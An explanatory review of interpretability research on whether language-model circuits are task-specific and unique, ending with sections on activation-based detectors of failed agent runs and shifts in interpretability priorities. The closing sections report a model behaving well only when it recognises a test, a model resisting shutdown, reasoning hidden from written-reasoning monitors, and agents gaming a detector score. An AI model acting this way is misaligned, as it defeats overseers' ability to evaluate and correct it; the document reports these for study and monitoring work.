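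Li and Subramani found 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads that belong to every one of the six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. One head attends mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Another attends to the tokens that matter for the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in IOI. It looks like a general-purpose head for finding relevant tokens, but the only evidence is its attention on 16 prompts per task.

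### What neurons and features add

Neuron-level circuits differ greatly in size, and the specificity gap does not correct for this. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 2,600. The model still lost at least 55% of its accuracy on ARC Challenge when the small circuit was removed, compared with at most 31% for the other circuits. This is good evidence of specificity because removing more neurons would be expected to do more damage. The CopyColors circuit has about 6,900 neurons, compared with about 1,200 in the others, so size may explain part of its gap.

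IOI is the exception at this level, since removing its neuron-level circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. An experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples also left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Even with low reuse, the model could therefore solve every example by the same procedure, using different features for "Mary" than for "John".

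Features did not otherwise resolve the trade-off. Their average reuse in Gemma 2 2B was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The main advantage of features was smaller circuits, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

The Boolean logic task can't show whether the circuit is specific in Gemma 2 2B. The model got 51% of the test questions right, and guessing would give 50%, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy much.

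### Overlap depends on the method

At the component level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. Changing the method therefore changes the circuit more than changing the task does, so a researcher who compares circuits from papers that used different methods could mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks. At the neuron level, changing the task changes the circuit more, with an index of 0.16 between methods and no more than 0.12 between tasks.

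The index also needs a baseline, because large circuits overlap whatever the tasks are. Any two sets of 22 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B share at least 18, which gives an index of at least 0.69. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG produced identical circuits for Boolean logic and IOI. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained models to use two different mechanisms and found an overlap of 0.21 between their circuits, where circuit size alone would give 0.14.

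Circuits for different tasks can contain the same MLP blocks but connect them differently, so comparing only their components can miss differences between them. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Every circuit contained every MLP block, yet the median overlap between two circuits' connections was only 0.11.

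In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna and colleagues also measured *cross-task faithfulness* by running one task's circuit alone on another task. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the other task, while cross-task ablation tests whether it is necessary. Swapping the two tasks can change the result. The circuit for naming a word's category recovered 61% of the model's performance on naming the country a capital city belongs to, but the country circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. The circuits' overlap was 0.58 in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference.

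### A shared algorithm or parts that every task needs

Overlap between circuits can also be a finding in itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. In Colored Objects, the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and has to give the colour of one object. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. The main difference was that the IOI circuit uses S-Inhibition heads to turn the name movers away from the wrong name, while the Colored Objects circuit uses other heads to point them towards the right colour. The paper concluded that the model solves both tasks with largely the same algorithm.

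"Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models" made the Colored Objects circuit behave more like the IOI circuit by forcing three S-Inhibition heads and a negative name mover to attend to the wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because choosing the wrong colours required knowing the right answer. The negative name mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and changing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the S-Inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and this is better evidence because the name movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

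Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind do not distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. The objection is only partly fair to Merullo and colleagues, who also examined two less similar tasks. The circuit for choosing a later year shared 17% of its components with IOI and 22% with Colored Objects, and the circuit for naming capitals shared 25% with each. The 78% is the number of shared heads divided by all the heads in either circuit, so MLP blocks cannot explain it. Calculated the same way, the figures for the less similar tasks fall to between 9% and 13%. A more direct test would ablate the 25 shared heads and check whether the model could still choose years and name capitals.

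Two tasks can also share an algorithm without sharing heads. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, but several of the XL heads performed the same function on both tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore advises against assuming either reuse or no reuse in a new setting. It also says that when two tasks both require a yes-or-no answer, their circuits may overlap because of how the model produces that answer. The same concern applies to CopyColors and ARC, which are both multiple-choice.

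Li and Subramani concede that their criticism assumes task circuits should be distinct. A model may instead learn reusable operations, which could be part of how it generalises to new tasks. Low specificity would then weaken a claim that the circuit explains one task, but the shared parts would still be worth studying.

### Specific to a task or to a family of tasks

The result of a specificity test depends on the tasks in the comparison. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effects, replaced those neurons' activations with their values on an altered problem, and tested the model on all the other tasks.

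Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Neurons chosen for their effect on one task are therefore often important to related tasks. A circuit for addition could seem very specific when compared against questions about emotions, but much less specific when compared against subtraction. Li and Subramani's set included only one pair of closely related tasks, the two ARC tasks. The neuron-level circuits for those two tasks overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeded 0.19.

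Differences in vocabulary could produce a similar pattern, since social problems mention people and physical problems mention materials. But Han and colleagues did not find the division between the three kinds of reasoning in GPT-2, which represents these words but cannot do the reasoning tasks.

### Sorting features by the tasks that use them

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) offers a way to report both separation and use across tasks. EEG records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers looked for 63 features that specialists already calculate from these recordings, such as the power in a frequency band, in three models on five clinical tasks. This gave 945 combinations of model, task and feature.

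For each combination, they used probes to find the layer where the feature was easiest to read. If the probe passed its controls, they erased the feature at that layer and measured the drop in performance. They counted the model as using the feature if the drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and larger than the drop from erasing random directions. They then grouped the features by how many tasks the model used them for.

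| Label | Rule | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Representation-causal | Readable, and erasing it harms performance | 648 of 945 combinations |
| Encoded-only | Readable, but erasing it fails the test | 199 of 945 |
| Not encoded | The probe fails | 98 of 945 |
| Universal candidate | All three models use it on at least two tasks | 50 of 63 features |
| Task-specific | All three models use it on exactly one task | 7 of 63 |
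| Model-specific | Some model uses it, but all three never do on the same task | 6 of 63 |

The "encoded-only" label is useful because it records a successful probe without implying that the model uses the feature. The cross-task labels are less strict than their names suggest. A "universal" feature needs support on only two of the five tasks, and a "task-specific" one may have effects on other tasks that were too small to detect. The number of features that passed ranged from 6 for one model on stress detection to all 63 for another on seizure detection. At most six features could therefore have passed for all three models on stress detection.

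The scheme also doesn't test circuit reuse, because the researchers used a separately fine-tuned network for each task. A universal feature is therefore one that several networks use, and finding one doesn't show that two tasks share components within one network. Adapting the scheme to language models would require testing one model on every task and comparing the sizes of the effects.

### When to write "task-specific circuit"

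A researcher could reasonably call a circuit task-specific if removing it harms the task much more than removing random components of the same number and type, and much more than removing other tasks' circuits. Removing it should also leave the other tasks nearly intact. The ablation has to be mild enough that accuracy doesn't fall to chance on every task, and the other tasks should include closely related ones and at least one with the same answer format. If removing an "addition circuit" also harms other arithmetic tasks, "arithmetic circuit" would be a more accurate name.

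The components that Li and Subramani found only in the addition circuit come closest to meeting these standards, with a loss of 95% on addition and 25% on the other five tasks. But the second loss is not small, and none of those five tasks involves arithmetic. The result supports the claim that these components matter more for addition than for those tasks, but not that they form a circuit specific to addition.

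## Testing whether the circuit is unique and holds on other inputs

Suppose a circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own, and removing it makes the model fail at the task but not at other tasks. Calling it "the circuit for the task" also implies that no other set of components explains the behaviour equally well, and that the circuit works on prompts the researcher never tried.

A circuit can fail to be unique and fail to hold on other inputs in the version of the three-unit network with a spare copy of the label, whose output is 2·g·sign(a + b). The circuits {a, g} and {b, g} each answer every original input correctly on their own, so performance on those inputs doesn't favour either one. But suppose that on some new kind of prompt, a still equals the label while b is always 0. The full network and {a, g} still give the right answer, but {b, g} outputs 0. Testing new inputs shows whether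 a circuit still works on them, and can distinguish circuits that performed equally well on the original inputs.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested uniqueness by checking every possible circuit in a small network. The network had two hidden layers of three units and had been trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Of the possible circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, the researchers listed every way of reading its units as logic gates that fitted the units' activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

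They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. They found 159 assignments of neuron groups to variables, including at least one for each algorithm, in which every intervention on the algorithm had the same effect as the matching intervention on the network.

These counts overstate the problem. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit has few cases to match, and two circuits that differ by one connection count as two explanations. Networks that had to learn several functions at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. But the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

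### Two IOI circuits that share 4% of their connections

A language model has far too many possible circuits to enumerate, so Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2 and then searched for another that avoided it. Their method gives each connection a trainable score that determines whether the circuit keeps it. Training minimises

loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap

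The first three terms penalise wrong answers, large circuits, and circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model able to do the task. The overlap term converts the scores of connections that the earlier circuit used to values between 0 and 1 and adds them up, which penalises reusing those connections. Chen and colleagues then ran each circuit with every other connection set to zero.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. In a larger experiment, 20 circuits found with the overlap penalty had 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Another 20 circuits, found without the penalty, had 20 connections in common, so most of the variation came from the random starting points.

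One of Chen and colleagues' results casts doubt on their claim that several circuits for the task are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. When they cut the first circuit's connections, the rest of the model scored 46%, no better than guessing, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. The second circuit therefore does not keep the model doing the task when the first is cut. Either it needs some of the 96 connections it shares with the first, as the circuits {a, g} and {b, g} both need g, or connections outside it interfere.

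The 11 connections that appeared in all 20 circuits scored over 90% on their own, which is good evidence that the shared connections matter. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so two circuits can share most of the important connections and still have an index of 4%.

From those 11, Chen and colleagues extracted a three-connection circuit that scored 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the three-connection circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it probably attends equally to every token and lowers the score of the repeated name twice. The circuit would then solve IOI by counting names, which isn't what the head does in the full model. A search may therefore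 assemble the model's parts into a circuit that works in isolation but follows a procedure the full model doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three connections are dispensable. When they barred the search from using these connections, it found no circuit for IOI that scored above 80%, but it did find good circuits once they split the prompts by the order of the names. This split changes the task, because the right answer is always the first name in the sentence for one half of the prompts and always the second for the other. A circuit could succeed on either half without detecting which name appears twice.

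The variety of circuits also depends on how strictly the search defines the behaviour. With another search method, the two least similar IOI circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when they only had to favour the right answer, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for different sets of neurons that have the same effect, using two-step questions such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Patching in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Of the questions where the full set changed the answer, 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change it.

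Alternatives were more common when the right answer had only a small lead. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with an initial logit difference below 4 and in 4 of 13 above it, though Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results. Many small changes can overturn a small lead, so separate sets of neurons that do so need not be separate mechanisms.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a circuit search would return different circuits if the task stayed the same and only the words changed. In their copying task, the model is given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, where each letter stands for a word, and should output D. Four conditions each drew their words from a different frequency band, based on how often the words appear in the models' training data, and a fifth mixed the bands. The researchers searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm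 that removes connections when doing so barely changes the model's output. They ran it three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

The table gives the average Jaccard index for pairs of circuits and the average accuracy of circuits on their own condition and on the others. The last column shows how much of the circuits' accuracy remains when only the connections found in all five conditions are kept.

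| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions | Kept by connections in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

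Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. The transfer test ran each circuit on the other conditions' prompts, and accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. This is evidence against separate mechanisms for rare and common words, which a researcher who compared only the circuits' structure could have reported.

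One large gap, in Pythia-1.4B, is not visible in the averages. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the common-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

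Few connections appear in all five conditions, and in the largest model they keep only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. But connections that appear in at least three of the five recover at least 99% of that accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. We would expect this if several routes carry the same information and ACDC keeps a different selection each time. Repeated runs on the same band support this explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet circuits from one run worked about as well on another run's prompts.

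Two other pieces of evidence for interchangeability are weaker. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that adding a band's specific connections to the five-condition core helps other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helps that band. But in all five models, the gain on the band itself equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, to two decimal places. This suggests that they added every connection outside the core, including many that other bands' circuits also contain. They also copied the residual stream between prompts from different bands, and in models above 70M the output matched the answer to the prompt they copied from at least 94% of the time. Copying worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the finished answer, so this result is weak evidence about how the model found that answer.

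The scoring rule can hide these differences between circuits. A strict rule keeps only the connections the search selected. A looser rule, which Bayat Makou and colleagues say most studies use, keeps all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one selected connection. If the circuit contains a connection from head A to head B, the looser rule also lets A send its output everywhere else. For the five-condition core in Pythia-1.4B, the looser rule raises accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. A researcher who used it would think the core was nearly complete.

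As a positive control for the transfer test, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. Under one cue, the model should copy a word from the prompt, and under the other, it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules used different parts of the model. In these six, circuits scored 99.9% on their own rule and 58% on the other.

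The control shows that the procedure can detect two mechanisms that rely on different kinds of component. It could still miss a subtler difference, such as two frequency bands using the same connections at different token positions, because it keeps or removes each connection at all positions together. The one effect of frequency the researchers found was that the models reached their answer in later layers when the words were rare, even though circuits from different bands were largely interchangeable.

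### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

A researcher can also propose an algorithm and test whether the network implements it, instead of comparing circuits. *Causal abstraction* does this with an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher swaps a variable's value between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

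The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Given two pairs of items, the task is to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose a system computes d₁, whether the left pair matches, and d₂, the final answer, and then outputs d₂. In this description, d₁ has no effect on the output.

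We can define r as 1 when d₁ and d₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. On every input, r is 1 exactly when the right pair matches, so we can also describe the system as comparing the left pair, comparing the right pair, and combining the results. d₁ had no effect on the output in the first description, but in this one, changing d₁ while holding r fixed changes the output, because r can stay fixed only if d₂ changes too.

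Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
2. Every layer's activations are different for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
3. Every layer has some activation that would lead to any given output.
4. The algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
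5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an unrestricted map that aligns the network with it perfectly. Roughly, this is because the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select an activation that produces the right output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network.

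Researchers can train such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an IOI algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the order of the names is ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100% accuracy on held-out prompts in Pythia models with random weights. In the 410M model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout the model's training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

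One reply is to allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem. But a linear map will miss any variable that the network stores nonlinearly, and they see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Researchers face the same choice when they decide how flexible to make a probe.

Geiger and colleagues treat the choice of map as a version of an old problem in philosophy. Critics of early theories of computation argued that almost any object implements almost any program if we may pair physical states with computational states however we like. Geiger and colleagues therefore want to restrict which maps count, and argue that the best way to settle such questions is to look at generalisation and prediction.

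Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. They call the map in the proof a form of extreme overfitting. In one of their experiments, an algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, which they attribute to the map being too small. However, maps fitted to random networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out prompts, so testing on more prompts of the same kind isn't strict enough. A researcher should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model, and test the original map on new templates and names.

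### From the tested prompts to other prompts

A circuit can depend on its inputs in two ways. It may fail on new prompts, or a search on new prompts may return a different circuit. The copying experiments show that the second can happen even when the original circuit still works.

A fixed circuit's failures are more serious when the claim is about behaviour in general. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some ordinary prompts. They also cite Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that the circuits grouped into families by sentence template. The same name mover head could carry different signals in different families, so a model can use the same components on two prompts but perform different computations.

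The search for a circuit can be very sensitive to the examples used. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes cases where replacing the examples with others that represent the same concept, or adding or removing a few, changed the circuit substantially.

Sarkar and Deka (2026) measure this sensitivity in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*. They started with 56 sparse autoencoder features that Marks and colleagues had identified as part of a subject–verb agreement circuit in Pythia-70M. They ranked all 32,768 features at the same layer by estimated effect on the output, first on agreement prompts and then on general text.

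On agreement prompts, the top 1% of features included 24 of the 56, the top 2% included 43, and the top 5% included 55, a recall of 0.98. On general text, the top 5% included about two, a recall of 0.04. A random 5% of the features would include about three.

Sarkar and Deka tested which features a search would select and did not run the circuit, so their result doesn't show that the agreement circuit fails on general text. The next word in ordinary text seldom depends on agreement, so features that matter for agreement will have little effect on average. The top 5%, which gave the recall of 0.98, contains 1,639 features, and more than 96% of them are outside the circuit. Some match was also likely because Marks and colleagues had chosen their features by estimated effect on agreement prompts.

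Broad transfer isn't always evidence for a circuit claim. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the logit difference by 27% on the original questions and 24% on ten new ones. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from other questions changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. Like unit g, they supported the answer without carrying information about it, which is probably why the effect transferred.

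By contrast, the neurons that changed Scar to Simba had an effect that carried over to rephrasings of the same question but was much weaker on other questions, as we would expect from neurons that carry information about one film. A circuit should work on all the inputs its description covers. For example, a circuit for copying words should work on any words, but a circuit for recalling one fact should not affect recall of other facts.

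### Does non-uniqueness refute a circuit claim?

Chen and colleagues do not think their results discredit circuit research. They still regard the circuits as meaningful and causally relevant, but as members of a larger set of circuits that do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly suggest that a search samples from an equivalence class of circuits. On this view, a circuit claim is about the whole class rather than any single circuit.

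The claim that these components are enough to do the task remains true however many alternative circuits exist, but the claim that the model needs a particular head is false if the model can still do the task through a route that avoids it. A circuit that does the task only in isolation does not show that such a route exists, as the IOI results illustrate.

"The model solves the task with this algorithm" is true only if the circuits in the class share that algorithm. The copying task offers reasonable evidence that they do, because the connections common to all five conditions include most of a known copying mechanism, in which previous-token heads pass information to induction heads. In the XOR network, the explanations contain different algorithms, so considering the whole class instead of one circuit still does not determine which algorithm the network uses. IOI may be similar, because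 counting names is a different procedure from the one Wang and colleagues described.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers whether an explanation needs to be unique. If it is meant to predict or control a model, several explanations may serve equally well. The paper compares this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but make identical predictions. The comparison holds only for circuits that give the same predictions on every input. If circuits match only on the tested prompts, they are rival hypotheses, and a researcher can test them by finding a prompt on which their predictions differ.

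Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons a search might return several circuits: the search is unstable, many small subgraphs can reproduce the same computation, or the model contains several independent pathways. Their results support the first two explanations but do not establish the third, which would require removing several circuits from the same model. They recommend running a search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select. On the copying task, combining runs this way raised accuracy by about 5 points.

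## When a separating signal is enough

A company that wants to flag suspicious runs of an AI agent for human review needs a signal that reliably differs between good and bad runs. It doesn't need to find a unique, task-specific circuit. How much more evidence a project needs depends on what someone will do with the result.

### Matching the claim to the purpose

| Purpose | Claim needed | Tests a researcher could skip | Risk of skipping them |
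|---|---|---|---|
| Flag bad runs for review | A signal separates good runs from bad ones on the inputs met in use | Interventions and all circuit tests | The signal fails when the inputs or the model change, and nobody knows which changes to watch for |
| Steer or remove a behaviour | The model uses the signal, and editing it leaves other behaviour intact | Circuit tests, such as faithfulness and uniqueness | A backup pathway preserves the behaviour, at least on some prompts |
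| Explain one incident | A different value of the signal would have changed the outcome of that run | Tests on other inputs | The next incident has a different cause |
| Predict behaviour in untested conditions | A known mechanism produces the behaviour and will still operate in those conditions | Uniqueness, if all the rival circuits make the same prediction | The rivals disagree in a case that nobody checked |

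The purpose also determines which runs the signal has to separate. Runs on hard tasks fail more often, so a signal that mostly detects hard tasks can still help a company decide which runs to review. It can't help choose the best of several attempts at the same task, which requires a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones within that task.

Joshi and colleagues suggest a similar ordering in *Position*. They propose that a yes-or-no classifier works even if a method recovers the model's internal variables only as a linear mixture. Steering requires each concept's directions to be separate from those of other concepts. Knowledge editing, which changes individual facts, requires the method to recover each variable separately. They leave open how much precision each task needs in practice.

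A small example shows why a mixture is good enough for classification but not for steering. Suppose c records how harmful a request is, d records how angry the user is, and a layer stores two numbers:

h₁ = c

h₂ = c + d

The probe h₂ − h₁ recovers the user's anger exactly. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction, by subtracting 1 from h₁ and adding 1 to h₂, raises d by 2 and lowers c by 1, so the model would treat the request as less harmful. Raising h₂ alone would have changed only d, but we can't tell this from the probe's perfect accuracy.

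### A detector for failed agent runs

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents a detector that relies only on separation. The paper studies silent failures, where an agent leaves a task unfinished without raising an error. The main agent, Llama-3.1-8B, served simulated airline and retail customers in τ-bench, a benchmark that measures success by the final state of a database. In most failures the agent gave up, often by politely transferring the customer to a human.

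The detector measures how unusual each step of a run is:

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here h_t is the activation vector just before the agent takes step t, d is its number of dimensions, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each dimension in runs known to have succeeded. A run's score is its highest z_t. The detector therefore needs examples of successful runs but no labelled failures.

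The table gives the AUROC of this score and several baselines on 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated actions or text | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

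The text embedding measures how far the agent's messages are from those in successful runs. Pooling the two domains makes the embedding look worse than it is in either one. The judge, another language model, read each transcript and estimated the probability of failure. Naagarajan and Streif attribute the judge's poor performance to the benchmark, where a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one.

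The internal signal clearly beat transcript length and the text embedding in tests that Naagarajan and Streif had specified in advance. Step count did almost as well as the internal signal on airline runs. The internal score may partly reflect step count, because it uses the largest of a run's distances, which tends to be higher when there are more of them. Adjusting for transcript length lowered the score's AUROC to 0.679. The retail result is better evidence that the activations add information, since length and step count are weak predictors there, but only 18 retail runs succeeded.

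The detector also did worse on the failures that are hardest to catch by other means. When Naagarajan and Streif excluded runs with a tool error, which leaves a trace in the log, the AUROC was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720).

### Changing the simulated customer

A language model also played the customer, and Naagarajan and Streif tested whether the signals depended on which model they used for that role. When they replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with the open model Qwen2.5-32B, the text embedding's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, even though the embedding used only the agent's side of the conversation. The internal signal's AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.810. They conclude that the strength of a text monitor depends partly on who is talking to the agent.

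This comparison uses 21 successful runs with GPT-4o and 13 with Qwen. On airline runs alone, the text embedding still reached an AUROC of 0.745 with Qwen, so its sharp drop came from the retail runs or from pooling the domains. With GPT-4o, only five retail runs succeeded, and the internal signal's AUROC across all the retail runs was 0.473. The result is a good reason to test a monitor with several kinds of user, but weak evidence that the internal signal is stable.

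It also doesn't show what happens to a monitor that nobody updates, because Naagarajan and Streif calibrated the detector separately for each customer model. They tested an outdated detector by switching the airline agent from always choosing the most probable token to sampling. The AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old calibration and rose to 0.814 after recalibration. The small drop is encouraging, but the change to the agent was mild, and they warn that a calibration does not carry over to a different agent.

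### What a flag is worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a company sets the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of successful runs. A version that combines the internal signal with text and tool errors would catch about 32 failures and raise about 95 false alarms. About one in four flagged runs would be a failure, compared with one in 20 runs picked at random. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs failed, about 94% of the flags would be false alarms. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to rank runs for people to review.

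A circuit claim would add little for that purpose. The reviewer reads the run and decides whether it failed, so a wrong theory of the signal does no harm as long as the ranking is useful. Naagarajan and Streif do not know what the signal represents. When they broke the activations into sparse features, the best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the full distance.

The same signal was much worse at locating the fault. Among failed retail runs in the GPT-4o set, the step with the largest distance was the labelled point of failure 12% of the time, while always guessing the last step was right 96% of the time. Much of this gap comes from the labels, which usually mark where the agent gave up. Replaying runs from the larger set showed that only 66 of 596 failures contained a step that made the goal unreachable, so most had no decisive mistake to find.

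If a developer used the score in training and rewarded the agent for low scores, the agent could learn to fail in ways that still get low scores. The developer would then need evidence that lowering the score also reduces failures, which an AUROC measured before training can't provide.

### The case for judging methods by their results

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues published in December 2025, argues that researchers should judge interpretability by what it helps them do. They should choose a goal that matters for safety, then a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress towards that goal. They should try simple methods first and develop complex ones only when the simple ones fail.

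The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better.

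Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own disappointment with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 they measured progress by how well an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more from practical tasks. They had expected probes built on these features to generalise better to new kinds of input, but this turned out to be mostly false.

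Researchers can sometimes explain a behaviour without looking inside the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down, researchers read its written reasoning and saw that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. After they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Changing the prompt is also an intervention, and in this case it was easy to make and the result was clear.

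Google DeepMind doesn't want work on complete explanations to stop, but regards them as far out of reach. One obstacle is that other parts of a model compensate after an intervention, as backup heads do in GPT-2 Small. Cammarata is more optimistic, and offers the working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first separating them into features.

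Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may be losing their value. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Companies that need another way to monitor models now can't wait for a complete explanation of how the models work.

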